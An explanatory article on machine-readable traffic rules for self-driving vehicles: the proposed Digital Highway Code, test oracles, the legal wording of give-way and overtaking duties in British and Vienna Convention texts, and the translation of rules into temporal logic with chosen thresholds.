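# Machine-readable rules for automated driving and the problem of specifying what other road users will do

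## What machine-readable driving rules are and what they are for

Machine-readable driving rules are rules of the road in a form that a computer can apply while a vehicle is moving and use afterwards to check how the vehicle drove. Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers, who fill its gaps with common sense, and police officers and courts decide when a breach matters. Developers of self-driving vehicles have to decide what their software should do under the same rules, and a regulator has to find out whether the software does it. This is now a practical matter in Britain, where operators could begin applying on 22 May 2026 to run pilot services with self-driving taxis and buses, as the Department for Transport announced in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026).

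### Systems, specifications and two kinds of checking

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), their report on a review of the law for the British government, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission define an *automated driving system* as the hardware and software that performs the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, and noticing and responding to objects and events. Cruise control falls outside the definition because it does only some of this and the driver has to keep watching the road.

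No current automated driving system drives everywhere. Each has an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, places, hours or weather. One car may have several features with different domains, such as a motorway lane-keeping feature that needs a person in the driving seat and a parking feature that needs nobody aboard. The domain largely determines which rules a system will encounter. For example, a feature that works only on motorways does not need the rules on zebra crossings. Engineers call the vehicle being tested or governed by a rule the *ego vehicle*, to distinguish it from others on the road.

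A *specification* is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough for someone to check the system's behaviour against it. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) defines *verification* as gaining confidence that a system is correct with respect to its specification, and *validation* as checking that the specification itself is complete and accurate. *Certification* is an authority's legal recognition that the product complies. Suppose a specification requires a car to leave 1.5 metres when it overtakes a cyclist. The car passes verification if it leaves 1.5 metres in every test. Validation checks whether 1.5 metres is the right distance, and a single figure would probably fail, because the changes to British guidance that ministers laid before Parliament in December 2021 specified 1.5 metres at lower speeds and 2 metres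 at higher ones.

Specifications can also be too cautious. Koopman and colleagues discuss early attempts to define blame-free driving mathematically. One such definition would limit a car to 10 or 15 miles per hour on a street where a child is playing near parked cars, although they judge that people drive safely there at 20 to 25. More testing of the car would not reveal this fault in the formula, because a car that passed at 12 would be doing what its specification required.

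### The Highway Code as a source of rules

The Highway Code, the official guide for all road users in England, Scotland and Wales, is the obvious place to look for a specification of good driving in Britain. It mixes law with advice and uses different wording for each. According to The Highway Code's *Introduction*, rules that use "MUST" or "MUST NOT" are legal requirements. Disobeying one is an offence, and each includes a short reference to the legislation that creates it. Rules with "should", "should not", "do" or "do not" are advisory. For example, drivers *should* give way to pedestrians waiting at a zebra crossing and *must* give way to those already on it, so giving way becomes a legal requirement when a pedestrian steps onto the crossing.

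Breaking an advisory rule will not in itself lead to a prosecution, but a court may use the breach as evidence to help establish liability in any proceedings under the Traffic Acts. The legal definition of careless driving, for example, includes little about particular manoeuvres. A prosecutor who charges a driver with careless driving for cutting across a cyclist can cite the Code's advice against doing so as evidence that the driving was careless. The court then decides how much weight to give the breach.

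Anyone who turns the Code into software therefore has to record how binding each rule is as well as its content. Leaving out the advisory rules would be a mistake, because they contain much of what makes driving considerate. Under the government's draft safety principles of June 2026, self-driving vehicles are also expected to follow the Highway Code as well as traffic law, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026).

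*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) considers replacing "driver" with "automated driving system" wherever it occurs, and concludes that the specifications would still be ambiguous. Its example is the duty to take reasonable care, whose meaning depends on social norms that may change. This ambiguity does little harm with human learners, because the driving examiner interprets the Code and watches for breaches of it, but for software someone has to write down the interpretation beforehand.

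### The proposal for a Digital Highway Code

The paper by Koopman and colleagues contains the best-known British proposal for doing so. Five AI, a self-driving software company, published it, and its thirteen contributors included John McDermid, a specialist in safety-critical systems at the University of York. The paper is dated 2019 in York's repository but was already circulating in 2018.

Drivers in the United Kingdom covered 327 billion miles in 2016, and the police received reports of 137,000 accidents, or one for every 2.4 million miles. The paper argues that road testing alone would take billions of varied miles to show that a system matches human drivers, and that a change to the software could force the developer to start again. It therefore puts simulation at the centre of testing, in which a computer replays or generates enormous numbers of traffic situations and the system has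 to drive through them. These tests need a standard of conduct as well as a collision count, because a car can avoid every collision and still drive illegally or force everybody else to make room for it.

For that purpose the authors called for a Digital Highway Code, a "publicly-available, machine-readable and complete set" of traffic laws, driving codes and conventions. It would go well beyond the printed rules and include the exceptions that human drivers make without much thought: when and how a vehicle may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, when it may mount the pavement, and what it should do if the traffic lights are broken. It would also cover courtesy, including when an automated vehicle should let others merge into its lane and how far it is responsible for keeping traffic moving efficiently.

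The paper lists four uses for such a code. People could see, and argue about, how automated vehicles are supposed to behave on their roads. The code could also complement the testing of systems in simulated scenarios. In the other two uses, which require the most precision, the code would be used inside machines.

A *test oracle* is the procedure that decides whether a system has passed a test. Koopman and colleagues divide it into three parts: a generator that produces the expected result, a comparator that compares the actual result with it, and an evaluator that decides whether the two are close enough. In the overtaking example, the generator would supply 1.5 metres from the code, the comparator might find that the car left 1.4 metres, and the evaluator would decide whether that was close enough. Koopman and colleagues consider evaluation much harder than checking whether the car hit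 something. Bad driving often ends without a collision, and sometimes a collision is the safest option left.

A *runtime monitor* applies rules while the vehicle is on the road. The paper describes it as a simple program that runs alongside the complicated one and adds a layer of protection. An oracle evaluates a finished drive and can use what happened after a manoeuvre, but a monitor has to evaluate the manoeuvre before its consequences are known. A rule that suits one may therefore be nearly useless for the other.

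The word "complete" drew the most resistance to the proposal. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission quoted the passage in their first consultation paper, in November 2018. They accepted that a digital code might be desirable but expected it to be extremely difficult to produce. Many of the exceptions it would need exist only in drivers' common sense and in prosecutors' decisions not to bring a case. By 2022 the two Commissions had concluded that a digital rule book with precise rules for every instance was not possible, because nobody can predict every situation. They recommended a forum in which developers and regulators would work out how road rules apply. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, disagreed and told them that a precise code was feasible and that its own mathematical model of safe driving could be the basis for one.

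Others supported a less complete code. In responses published by the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart, Transport Systems Catapult, a transport research agency, doubted that anyone could write an unambiguous code for every combination of road, weather and traffic. It still saw value in putting the Highway Code's main principles into formal syntax, which a driving system could use as one layer of its decision-making. Five AI itself wanted the code to specify what a vehicle must achieve but not how. For instance, the code might cap the risk of harming a pedestrian without prescribing how a developer should calculate that risk.

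Drafting more rules won't overcome the objections to a complete code, but most of the proposed uses remain viable without one. An oracle can judge a car on the forty rules it contains even if good driving involves four hundred. The danger is that someone will assume a car that passes those forty also follows the rest.

### Data about roads and rules of conduct

People use "machine-readable" for two things that have little in common. In the same set of responses, the tribunal that hears appeals against traffic penalties and a body representing parking authorities jointly pointed out that digital mapping already allows "road rules data" to be included in digital traffic regulation orders. But such data would not specify how a car should behave at a junction.

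A traffic regulation order is the legal document with which a local authority sets a speed limit, closes a road, creates a bus lane or restricts parking. Swindon Borough Council's *Traffic Regulation Orders* lists one for the village of Sevenhampton that changes the speed limit on the C141, Roves Lane and Bellingham Lane, with works on site due to start in early November 2026. From such an order, a computer needs only the stretches of road, the limit and the date it takes effect. To check compliance, a program looks up the limit at the ego vehicle's position and compares it with the vehicle's speed, using only the order and the vehicle's own log.

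The obstacles are mostly administrative. The official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explain that authorities have traditionally kept these orders on paper or in separate systems, in formats that differ between authorities. The Act lets ministers require them in a common electronic form. The government's guidance on its *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* describes the digital version as an extract of the legal order, so the order itself remains the law. The Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* shows that the extract records the authority that made the order as a whole-number code and a description of the restriction as free text. Huseyin's *Digital TRO project enters 'beta phase'* (2025) reports that the service entered public testing in October 2025. According to *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a guide by AppyWay,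 which sells digitisation to councils, the detailed regulations were still to go before Parliament in late September 2026.

Drivers are advised to give way to pedestrians who are waiting to cross at a zebra crossing. A map can show where the crossing is, but not whether a woman standing beside it is waiting to cross, looking at her phone or talking to a neighbour, and the rule applies only if she is waiting. The developer has to decide how close to the kerb she must stand, which way she must face and for how long before the car treats her as waiting. These decisions interpret the rule, and two competent engineers could make them differently. If the criteria are too loose, the car will stop for people who do not want to cross, and if they are too strict, it will drive past people it should have let cross.

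Some rules involve both data and conduct. The 2018 consultation paper points out that some bus-lane orders let any vehicle enter the lane "for so long as may be necessary to avoid an accident". The lane's position and hours are data, but whether entering it was necessary is a question about conduct, and a digital extract can include this wording without helping a computer to answer that question. Completing the data is still much easier than specifying conduct, because a government can order every authority to publish in one format, but such an order would not settle what "waiting" means.

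### From rules to a safety case

A regulator wants to know whether a vehicle is safe enough for the roads it will use, as well as whether it keeps to rules of either sort. A developer answers this wider question with a *safety case*, which the Law Commissions describe as a document, or set of documents, that presents a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument that a system is safe in a given context. The nuclear, oil, gas and rail industries already use safety cases. A safety case consists of claims about safety, evidence, and an explicit argument that connects the two. For example, a developer might claim that its car turns safely across cycle lanes in one city and offer as evidence 100,000 simulated turns that the test oracle passed. The argument would then have to explain why success in those simulations is a reason to expect safe turns on the city's streets. This approach gives developers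 some freedom in choosing their tests and lets the regulator examine each step of their reasoning.

Turning across a cycle lane also raises a problem that speed limits and zebra crossings do not, because whether the ego vehicle complies depends on another road user's reaction. Under Rule H3 of The Highway Code, drivers should not turn at a junction if a cyclist, a horse rider or a horse-drawn vehicle going straight on would have to stop or swerve. The advice not to pull out if another driver would have to slow down depends on a reaction in the same way. A runtime monitor has to assess the turn before any reaction has happened. Afterwards, an oracle may find in the log that the cyclist braked, but the log does not show whether the car was the cause or the cyclist was slowing for the junction anyway. If the car waited, the log contains no reaction to check.

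Koopman and colleagues asked, as an open research question, how formal methods could express both the code itself and the expectations and behaviour of other road users. A program that applies Rule H3 needs a description of what cyclists do when a car turns in front of them, including how soon they notice, how hard they brake and when they would rather swerve. The rule does not contain this information, so the developer has to provide it.

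## What the rule against making another driver slow down says

Several rules in the Highway Code have the effect of forbidding a driver to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Each covers a different manoeuvre, and they differ in wording and legal force. The version that binds drivers at a give-way line is in separate regulations on traffic signs, and an international treaty contains another.

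### The Highway Code's versions

The broadest version of the rule concerns changing lane. Rule 133, in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, advises drivers to check their mirrors, and glance sideways if necessary, to make sure they will not force another road user "to change course or speed". Rule 167, in *Using the road (159 to 203)*, is narrower. It advises drivers not to overtake when they would "force another road user to swerve or slow down".

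Rule 167 is only advice, although its opening "DO NOT" in capitals makes it look like law. Rule 165 uses "MUST NOT", for example for overtaking that would take a driver into a bus lane during its hours of operation, and cites the legislation. A program that sorted the rules by their capital letters would put both in the same class.

The Code's rules for junctions deal less with other people's speed. Rule 170 advises drivers not to cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough for them to do so safely. Rule 172 legally requires drivers emerging over broken white lines to give way to traffic on the main road, but it does not define giving way. Rule 259, in The Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, advises, but does not legally require, drivers joining a motorway to give priority to traffic already on it and to match its speed so that they fit safely into the left-hand lane. Pushing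 in from a slip road is therefore not an offence under rule 259, although rule 144's general legal ban on driving without reasonable consideration for others still applies.

| Manoeuvre | Rule | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane | 133 | Make sure not to force anyone to change course or speed | Advice |
| Overtaking | 167 | Do not force anyone to swerve or slow down | Advice |
| Turning across a cyclist or horse rider going ahead | H3 | Do not cause them to stop or swerve | Advice |
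| Emerging at any junction | 170 | Wait for a gap large enough to join safely | Advice |
| Emerging at a give-way line | 172 | Give way to traffic on the main road | Legal duty |
| Entering a roundabout | 185 | Give priority to traffic from the right | Advice, but a legal duty at mini-roundabouts |
| Joining a motorway | 259 | Give priority and match speed | Advice |

The wording also changes over time. The Highway Code's *Updates* dates rule H3 and changes to rules 167 and 170 to 29 January 2022. A digital copy of any of these rules therefore needs a date as well as a rule number.

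The Highway Code also has advice for the driver on the main road. Its rules advise people when to give way to others, but do not give anybody the right of way. Drivers should be prepared for road users emerging at junctions (rule 146), and should slow down and hold back if someone does pull out (rule 147). A driver being overtaken should slow down if necessary to let the other vehicle pass (rule 168).

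Drivers can misuse this advice as an excuse for pulling out. A reader of the trade magazine Commercial Motor once described braking heavily for a car that had come out over a give-way line. When the reader caught up with the car, its driver became abusive and said the reader should have slowed down to let him out. Under rule 147, drivers should slow down once someone has made that mistake, but the rule doesn't give anyone permission to pull out. Planning software could go wrong in the same way if it assumed that everyone on the main road would follow rule 147, because it would then treat almost any gap as usable.

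### The legal duty at a give-way line

Schedule 9 of *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016) gives the legal meaning of the broken white lines. No vehicle may pass the line into the major road "in a manner or at a time likely to endanger" the driver of a vehicle there or a passenger in it, or to cause that driver to change speed or course "in order to avoid an accident". Section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which makes it an offence to disobey certain signs, applies to the line.

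Either result is enough for a breach. The word "likely" seems to apply to both, so a driver can breach the duty by pulling out when either result is probable, even if neither happens.

Small differences in wording between neighbouring paragraphs affect whom the rules protect. The paragraph on the triangular give-way sign forbids endangering "any person", which would include a pedestrian crossing the major road, whereas the paragraph on the line mentions only people in vehicles on that road. The stop sign has the same test as the give-way sign and adds a duty to stop first. For level crossings, the regulations mention a change of speed but not a change of course, presumably because a train cannot swerve, so even this plain legal wording depends on an assumption about what the other driver can do.

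The phrase "in order to avoid an accident" excludes a driver who slows to read a road sign or to be polite. It is harder to decide how much the phrase includes. Suppose a car has pulled out and is doing 20 miles per hour, 90 metres ahead of a driver who is doing 30. She is closing on it at about 4.5 metres per second and would hit it in 20 seconds if she did nothing, but she eases off the accelerator long before that. Strictly speaking, she has changed her speed in order to avoid an accident, although most people would call this ordinary traffic. A sensible reader would probably limit the phrase to accidents that were about to happen, but the regulations contain no figure for how soon.

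The rule also leaves unclear whose judgement counts. A nervous driver may brake to avoid a collision that would never have occurred, and her purpose would still fit the wording. Judging by purpose makes the ego vehicle's compliance depend on her state of mind, while judging by necessity requires working out what would have happened if she had not braked.

### "Abruptly" in the Vienna Convention

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, is a treaty that aims to make traffic rules uniform between countries. Under its definition of giving way, a driver must not continue or resume a manoeuvre if doing so "might compel" other drivers to change the direction or speed of their vehicles "abruptly".

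The driver who eased off over 20 seconds did not slow abruptly, so the car ahead of her gave way in the Vienna sense, even if it breached the British regulations read literally. In other situations the treaty is stricter. For example, a bend may hide the main road, with a one-in-fifty chance that a car is coming round it fast enough to have to brake hard. Pulling out then fails the treaty's test because it *might* compel a driver to brake abruptly, but it passes the British test because it is hardly *likely* to cause any braking at all. Neither text is stricter in every case, so a developer who programs a car to satisfy one cannot assume that it satisfies the other.

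Other articles of the *Convention on Road Traffic* set different limits for different manoeuvres. An overtaking driver must be able to pass without "endangering or interfering with" oncoming traffic and move back in without inconveniencing the person overtaken. A driver who stays out to overtake a second vehicle on a multi-lane road need only avoid "undue inconvenience" to faster drivers coming up behind. A driver making a U-turn must not endanger or impede anyone. "Interfering" and "impeding" could easily cover making another driver slow gently, which the definition of giving way permits.

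In the road rules published by the Northern Territory Government in Australia, giving way at a give-way line means that the driver must slow down and, if necessary, stop to avoid a collision. This definition covers only what the driver giving way must do and doesn't mention the other driver's speed. But whether stopping is necessary still depends on whether the other driver would brake. If a car's software assumes that other drivers will brake, it will seldom determine that the car needs to stop.

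### Four things the wording leaves open

What counts as slowing is not obvious. Rule 133 refers to any change of speed, so it covers a driver who accelerates to get past before the gap closes, but rule 167 refers only to swerving and slowing down. Rule H3 mentions stopping and swerving. A cyclist who brakes from 15 miles per hour to 5 has neither stopped nor swerved, although the same rule's advice to give way to cyclists would presumably cover the case. A driver accelerating away from a roundabout might hold her speed at 20 miles per hour because a car has come out in front of her. Her speed has not dropped, but it is lower than it would have been. Anyone who writes the test has to choose whether to compare her speed with what it was a moment earlier or with what it would have been without the other car.

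The second comparison, like any claim about cause, requires a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if the ego vehicle had acted differently. Saying that the ego vehicle made a driver slow down implies that she would not have slowed if it had waited, and nobody can record what she would have done. The texts also use verbs of different strength. "Cause" requires only that one event led to the other, while "force" and "compel" suggest that the driver had no reasonable alternative.

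Only the Vienna definition includes a term for how much slowing is too much, "abruptly", and it gives no number. Engineers who formalise the rule have to replace the word with a limit on deceleration or on the time between vehicles. One limit may not suit everyone, since braking that a car driver barely notices can unbalance a passenger standing on a bus.

The texts differ most over how sure a driver needs to be, before pulling out, that nobody will have to react. Rule 166 of The Highway Code advises against overtaking "if there is any doubt", and rule 133 advises drivers to "make sure". The Vienna definition uses "might", and the British regulations use "likely". The standards these words set range from near certainty to roughly a better-than-even chance, and a runtime monitor needs one of them specified before the car moves.

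A test oracle that judges only by the result will fail a car when another driver reacts in a way nobody could have foreseen, and pass a car that took a risk and was lucky. To judge the decision fairly, the oracle needs a record of what the ego vehicle had detected and predicted when it pulled out.

### Hard cases

These gaps matter in ordinary traffic. In each of the following cases, the ego vehicle pulls out of a side road across a give-way line while a driver approaches on the main road.

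Suppose the approaching driver lifts her foot off the accelerator and loses two miles per hour. The ego vehicle has given way in the Vienna Convention's sense. Under the British regulations, whether it has given way depends on whether she would otherwise have hit it, and how soon. Rule 133, which would apply if the ego vehicle were changing lane, sets no minimum for how much slowing counts, so an oracle that applied it literally would fail the ego vehicle. It would also fail many vehicles that did not cause the slowing, because drivers' speeds vary by a mile or two per hour without any outside cause.

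She may instead slow down to be kind, opening a gap and perhaps flashing her headlights. Nobody has forced or compelled her and she is not avoiding an accident, so none of these texts counts her slowing against the ego vehicle. But her speed trace may look the same as that of a driver who had to brake. The order of events helps a little, since if the ego vehicle was standing still when she began to slow, it did not cause her to slow by pulling out. But if it had been creeping over the line, she may have slowed because she feared what it would do next. The ego vehicle cannot rely on the headlights either, because Rule 111 of The Highway Code advises drivers never to assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. It has to judge from her movement whether she is letting it out.

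The *Convention on Road Traffic* favours this kind of slowing in one situation. It recommends that national laws require drivers in built-up areas to slow down, and if necessary stop, for buses leaving marked stops. A test that treated every case of slowing as a violation would fail a bus for pulling out in the way this recommendation is meant to allow.

Suppose the driver was about to slow anyway because the lights ahead of her are red. The ego vehicle has then caused only the braking that she would not have done on an empty road. If she brakes two seconds early because of it, it has caused two seconds of braking, but an oracle could work this out only from a model of how she normally approaches a red light. A driver slowing to turn left into the side road would also have braked anyway, but the ego vehicle can be less sure of what she will do. Rule 170 of The Highway Code advises anyone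 waiting at a junction not to assume that a vehicle signalling left will turn. The ego vehicle should therefore wait for better evidence than the indicator, even if she does turn and an oracle would later find that pulling out at once would have affected nobody.

Whether the ego vehicle should have waited for a speeding driver depends on what it could have detected or predicted. Suppose it is pulling out of a side road with a clear view of 80 metres and needs 5 seconds to get out and up to speed. A car doing the limit of 30 miles per hour covers that distance in 6 seconds, so its driver need not react, but a car doing 50 covers it in 3.6 seconds and has to brake. The British regulations do not excuse a driver who pulls out in front of someone who is speeding, and the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires drivers to consider other road users' actual position, direction and speed before manoeuvring.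 The ego vehicle should therefore have waited if the fast car was in view. If the car came into view just after the ego vehicle moved off, whether it should have waited depends on how likely such speeds are on that road. A developer has to estimate this from data about drivers, and the estimate will differ between a quiet residential street and a straight road at two in the morning.

The distracted driver is the worst case for an oracle that checks only for braking and swerving. She is looking at her phone, does not see the ego vehicle pull out, and carries on at the same speed, missing it by half a metre. The oracle would pass the manoeuvre because no driver changed speed or course. The manoeuvre still breaches the regulations in two separate ways. Pulling out so close was likely to endanger her, and it was likely to make a driver in her position brake, whether or not she did.

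Braking also spreads to the vehicles behind. The approaching driver may slow gently while the van behind her, following much too closely, has to brake hard. Rule 126 of The Highway Code advises leaving a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads and enough space on any road to stop safely, so the van driver is partly to blame. An oracle that measures only the nearest vehicle will record the gentle braking and miss the dangerous braking behind it. If the oracle counts every vehicle in the line, the ego vehicle becomes responsible for how closely other drivers follow each other, including some its sensors could not detect. "Another road user" and "the driver of another vehicle" could each mean the van driver, and whoever applies the texts must decide whether the ego vehicle caused the hard braking.

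Finally, traffic may be so dense that no gap ever appears. A car that must never make anyone slow down would then wait at the line, or at the end of a slip road, until the rush hour was over, and would make the drivers queuing behind it slow down too. Human drivers get out because somebody lets them in, or because they edge forward until somebody does. Rule 134 of the Code partly addresses this by recommending merging in turn, but only where it is safe and vehicles are moving very slowly, as on the approach to road works. It advises against merging in turn at high speed, and the Code has no equivalent for an ordinary side road.

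### The United Nations version of 2026

The drafters of the new United Nations regulation on automated driving systems faced the same difficulty. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of their draft barred unreasonable disruption to traffic. On 28 April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed revising the guidance on that paragraph to make clear that a system does not breach it merely because other people have to adapt their speed to the system. The revision replaced "prevent normal interaction" with "allow normal interaction", and "require other road users" with "may technically require other road users". GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the proposal in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

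The British examples were using on-ramps, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at unprotected turns, which cross oncoming traffic without a signal to hold it back. In the last two, the automated vehicle makes others slow down by slowing or stopping itself. A literal ban on affecting anyone's speed would therefore forbid a car to stop at a red light with another car behind it. The Highway Code avoids this problem by attaching its versions of the rule to particular manoeuvres, such as changing lane. A general rule about disruption has no such limit, so it needs the word "unreasonable". Without that word, ordinary driving would break the rule, as the guidance acknowledges by using the word "technically".

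The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body responsible, adopted the regulation at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, and it is now number 185. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the final amendments to the text as concerning numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, and does not mention disruption to traffic. The regulation has a parallel global version for countries with other approval systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley on the draft of that version, describes the draft's performance requirements as general and qualitative.

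The guidance is still a draft, meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party in charge of it asked in September for the World Forum to consider adopting it in March 2027. The British wording gives examples only of interaction that the rule permits. Even if that wording stays in the final version, a developer will still have to decide how hard a motorway driver may have to brake for a car joining from the slip road before normal interaction becomes unreasonable disruption.

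## How driving rules are translated into logic

Before a computer can check a traffic rule, someone has to rewrite it as a formula whose terms a vehicle's sensors or a simulator can measure. A limit on how hard another driver may have to brake would be one number in that translation. Researchers have translated German, British and other rules by hand, and more recently with language models. They broadly agree on the logic but differ on how to handle words such as "safe", "dense" and "too close", and that choice largely determines which drivers are judged to comply.

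### One rule, step by step

German traffic regulations forbid drivers to speed up while another vehicle is overtaking them. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates this and several other rules for dual carriageways into logic. The overtaking rule is short enough to illustrate every stage of the translation.

The translator first separates a rule's condition from its duty. In the rule about being overtaken, the condition is that another vehicle is overtaking, and the duty is not to speed up. That rule has no exceptions. If a rule has exceptions, the translator adds them to the condition in negative form. For example, the ban on passing on the right applies if the car is not in an acceleration lane, not in dense traffic, and so on.

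The translator then lists the terms and turns each into a *predicate*, a statement that is either true or false of a vehicle at a given moment. Esterle and colleagues count a car as being overtaken when another vehicle is on its left and less than 3 metres away. They count it as speeding up when its acceleration exceeds 0.5 metres per second squared. Both tests need only positions and speeds, which a recording of traffic contains. Joined together, the predicates give this formula:

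*always* ((to the right of another vehicle *and* near it) → *not* accelerating)

The arrow means "implies". In words, at every moment, if the car is to the right of another vehicle and near it, the car is not accelerating.

The last stage is to test the formula on recordings of real traffic. Esterle and colleagues used software that converts a formula into a small state machine, which checks a recording moment by moment and flags violations. These tests helped them find errors in their predicates.

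The formula is precise, but it does not quite match the German rule. It allows a car that is being overtaken to accelerate at 0.4 metres per second squared for five seconds, which adds about 7 kilometres per hour to its speed. It also treats a car as violating the rule if it moves off briskly beside a stationary one in a two-lane queue, although nobody is overtaking it. A lower limit on acceleration would rule out the gradual speeding-up but would also count more cars in queues as violations.

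Rizaldi and colleagues, who had previously worked on German overtaking rules, divided the translation of a rule into two parts, and Esterle and colleagues adopted their terms. *Codification* expresses the rule's structure in logic, and *concretisation* replaces its words with measurable conditions. The rule about being overtaken took one line to codify, but concretising it introduced two numbers that are not in the law.

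### Always, eventually and until

The "always" in the formula comes from *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what holds over time. The most common version, linear temporal logic, treats a drive as a series of moments. "Always p" is true if p holds now and at every later moment, and "eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later moment. "p until q" is true if q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it.

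Rule 171 of the Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and advises them to wait for a safe gap before moving off. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, give a formula for it that amounts to this:

stop sign at the junction → *always* (stopped *until* (safe gap *and* (safe gap *until* the car enters)))

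Read aloud, the formula means that if there is a stop sign at the junction, then it is always the case that the car stays stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the car enters the junction. The second "until" makes explicit that a gap that closes before the car moves does not count, which the English rule leaves to common sense.

The formula also has some consequences that were probably unintended. Under the standard definition of "until", the second condition has to come true at some point, so a car that waits for ever because the traffic never clears breaks the rule. The "always" also keeps the duty in force after the car has left the junction, so on a strict reading no car could comply by crossing once and driving on. A program will apply the formula literally in both cases, while a person who knows the rule's purpose will overlook these problems.

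Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not how long they take. A car that switched off its fog lights an hour after the fog had cleared would satisfy a rule that it must eventually switch them off. *Metric temporal logic* adds time limits, such as "within the next ten seconds" or "throughout the last five". *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car crossing into a motorway exit lane, which should have had its indicator on continuously for, say, the previous five seconds. Without the time limit, a driver who switched the indicator on at the last moment would satisfy the rule.

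*Signal temporal logic* shows whether a car complies with a rule and gives a score for how far it is above or below the requirement. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider this useful for duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance. If the formula requires 30 metres, a car that keeps 28 might score −2 and a car that keeps 10 might score −20, so a test oracle can distinguish a slight shortfall from tailgating.

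### Where the numbers come from

German law relaxes the ban on passing on the right when traffic is dense, but it gives no figure for density. Esterle and colleagues had to choose one, along with several other figures.

| Term | Measurable condition | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | Eight or more vehicles within 20 m | The researchers |
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | 10 km/h faster | A court ruling about lorries |
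| Near another vehicle, when being overtaken | Within 3 m | The researchers |
| Near another vehicle, when merging in turn | Within 5 m | The researchers |
| Close to the end of a lane | 55 m left on a German road, 20 m on a Chinese one | The researchers, who allowed for the German lane narrowing earlier |

Only the speed difference has any legal backing, and the researchers extended it from lorries to cars because they had no other figure. "Near" has two meanings, depending on the rule.

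Courts can settle the meaning of a word in a traffic rule as well as the value of a number. Rizaldi and colleagues defined overtaking as changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. German courts have held that passing is enough, and Esterle and colleagues used the courts' definition. A driver who passes a lorry and then stays in the outer lane has overtaken it under that definition, but not under the one Rizaldi and colleagues used.

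Rizaldi and colleagues used physics to define "safe". The German regulations require an overtaking driver not to endanger traffic approaching from behind. According to Esterle and colleagues, Rizaldi's group interpreted this as keeping a safe distance from the vehicle that will be behind after the lane change. Rizaldi's group also proved their safe-distance predicate correct in a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically, which is a stronger guarantee than any of the chosen thresholds has.

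The guarantee still depends on assumptions about braking and reaction times. Suppose the ego vehicle moves in front of another car, both are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the driver behind takes one second to react. If both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the driver behind needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision when the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can. If her car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, she needs about 49 metres. A theorem prover can confirm both calculations, but not how well her brakes work or whether she is paying attention. Esterle and colleagues point out that the maximum braking figure is not clearly defined and may change with the road surface.

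*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Maierhofer and colleagues translated German motorway rules into logic. They extracted the rules, concretised them by choosing numbers, defined the predicates, and then assembled formulas in metric temporal logic. According to Manas and colleagues, Maierhofer's group later extended the approach to right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections. Because concretisation is a separate stage, a lawyer can dispute a threshold without having to read the logic.

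### Vague phrases that need a calculation

Harper and colleagues turned rules from the Highway Code into *assertions*, which are conditions that a database checks against a recorded or simulated drive. Under Rule 163, drivers should not get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. The researchers defined "too close" as closer than the car's thinking distance plus its braking distance, and applied the check whenever the car overlaps the centre line.

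Harper and colleagues' formula for stopping distance gives a minimum of about 52 metres at 50 miles per hour. The two-second gap in Rule 126 is about 45 metres at that speed, so the assertion is stricter than the Code's advice for following another vehicle. As worded, it would also fail nearly every overtaking manoeuvre, because the car crosses the centre line again on its way back, when it has only just passed the other vehicle. Harper and colleagues regard manual review as the only practical way to verify such a translation, but running this assertion on a few ordinary overtakes would probably have exposed the fault sooner.

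Rule 162 advises drivers to make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. The distance needed depends on the speeds of the vehicles and on how briskly the driver overtakes. Harper and colleagues therefore modelled the whole manoeuvre, from pulling out to cutting back in, and calculated the distance required for three driving styles, which they called relaxed, nominal and aggressive.

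They then simulated a car overtaking a parked vehicle at 25 miles per hour while an oncoming car approached at the same speed. The overtaking car followed the same path each time, and only its initial distance from the oncoming car changed.

| Distance to the oncoming car | What happened | Verdict if relaxed | Verdict if nominal | Verdict if aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.43 m | Safe overtake | Fail | Pass | Pass |
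| 58.33 m | Near miss, within 1 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 35.63 m | Head-on collision | Fail | Fail | Fail |

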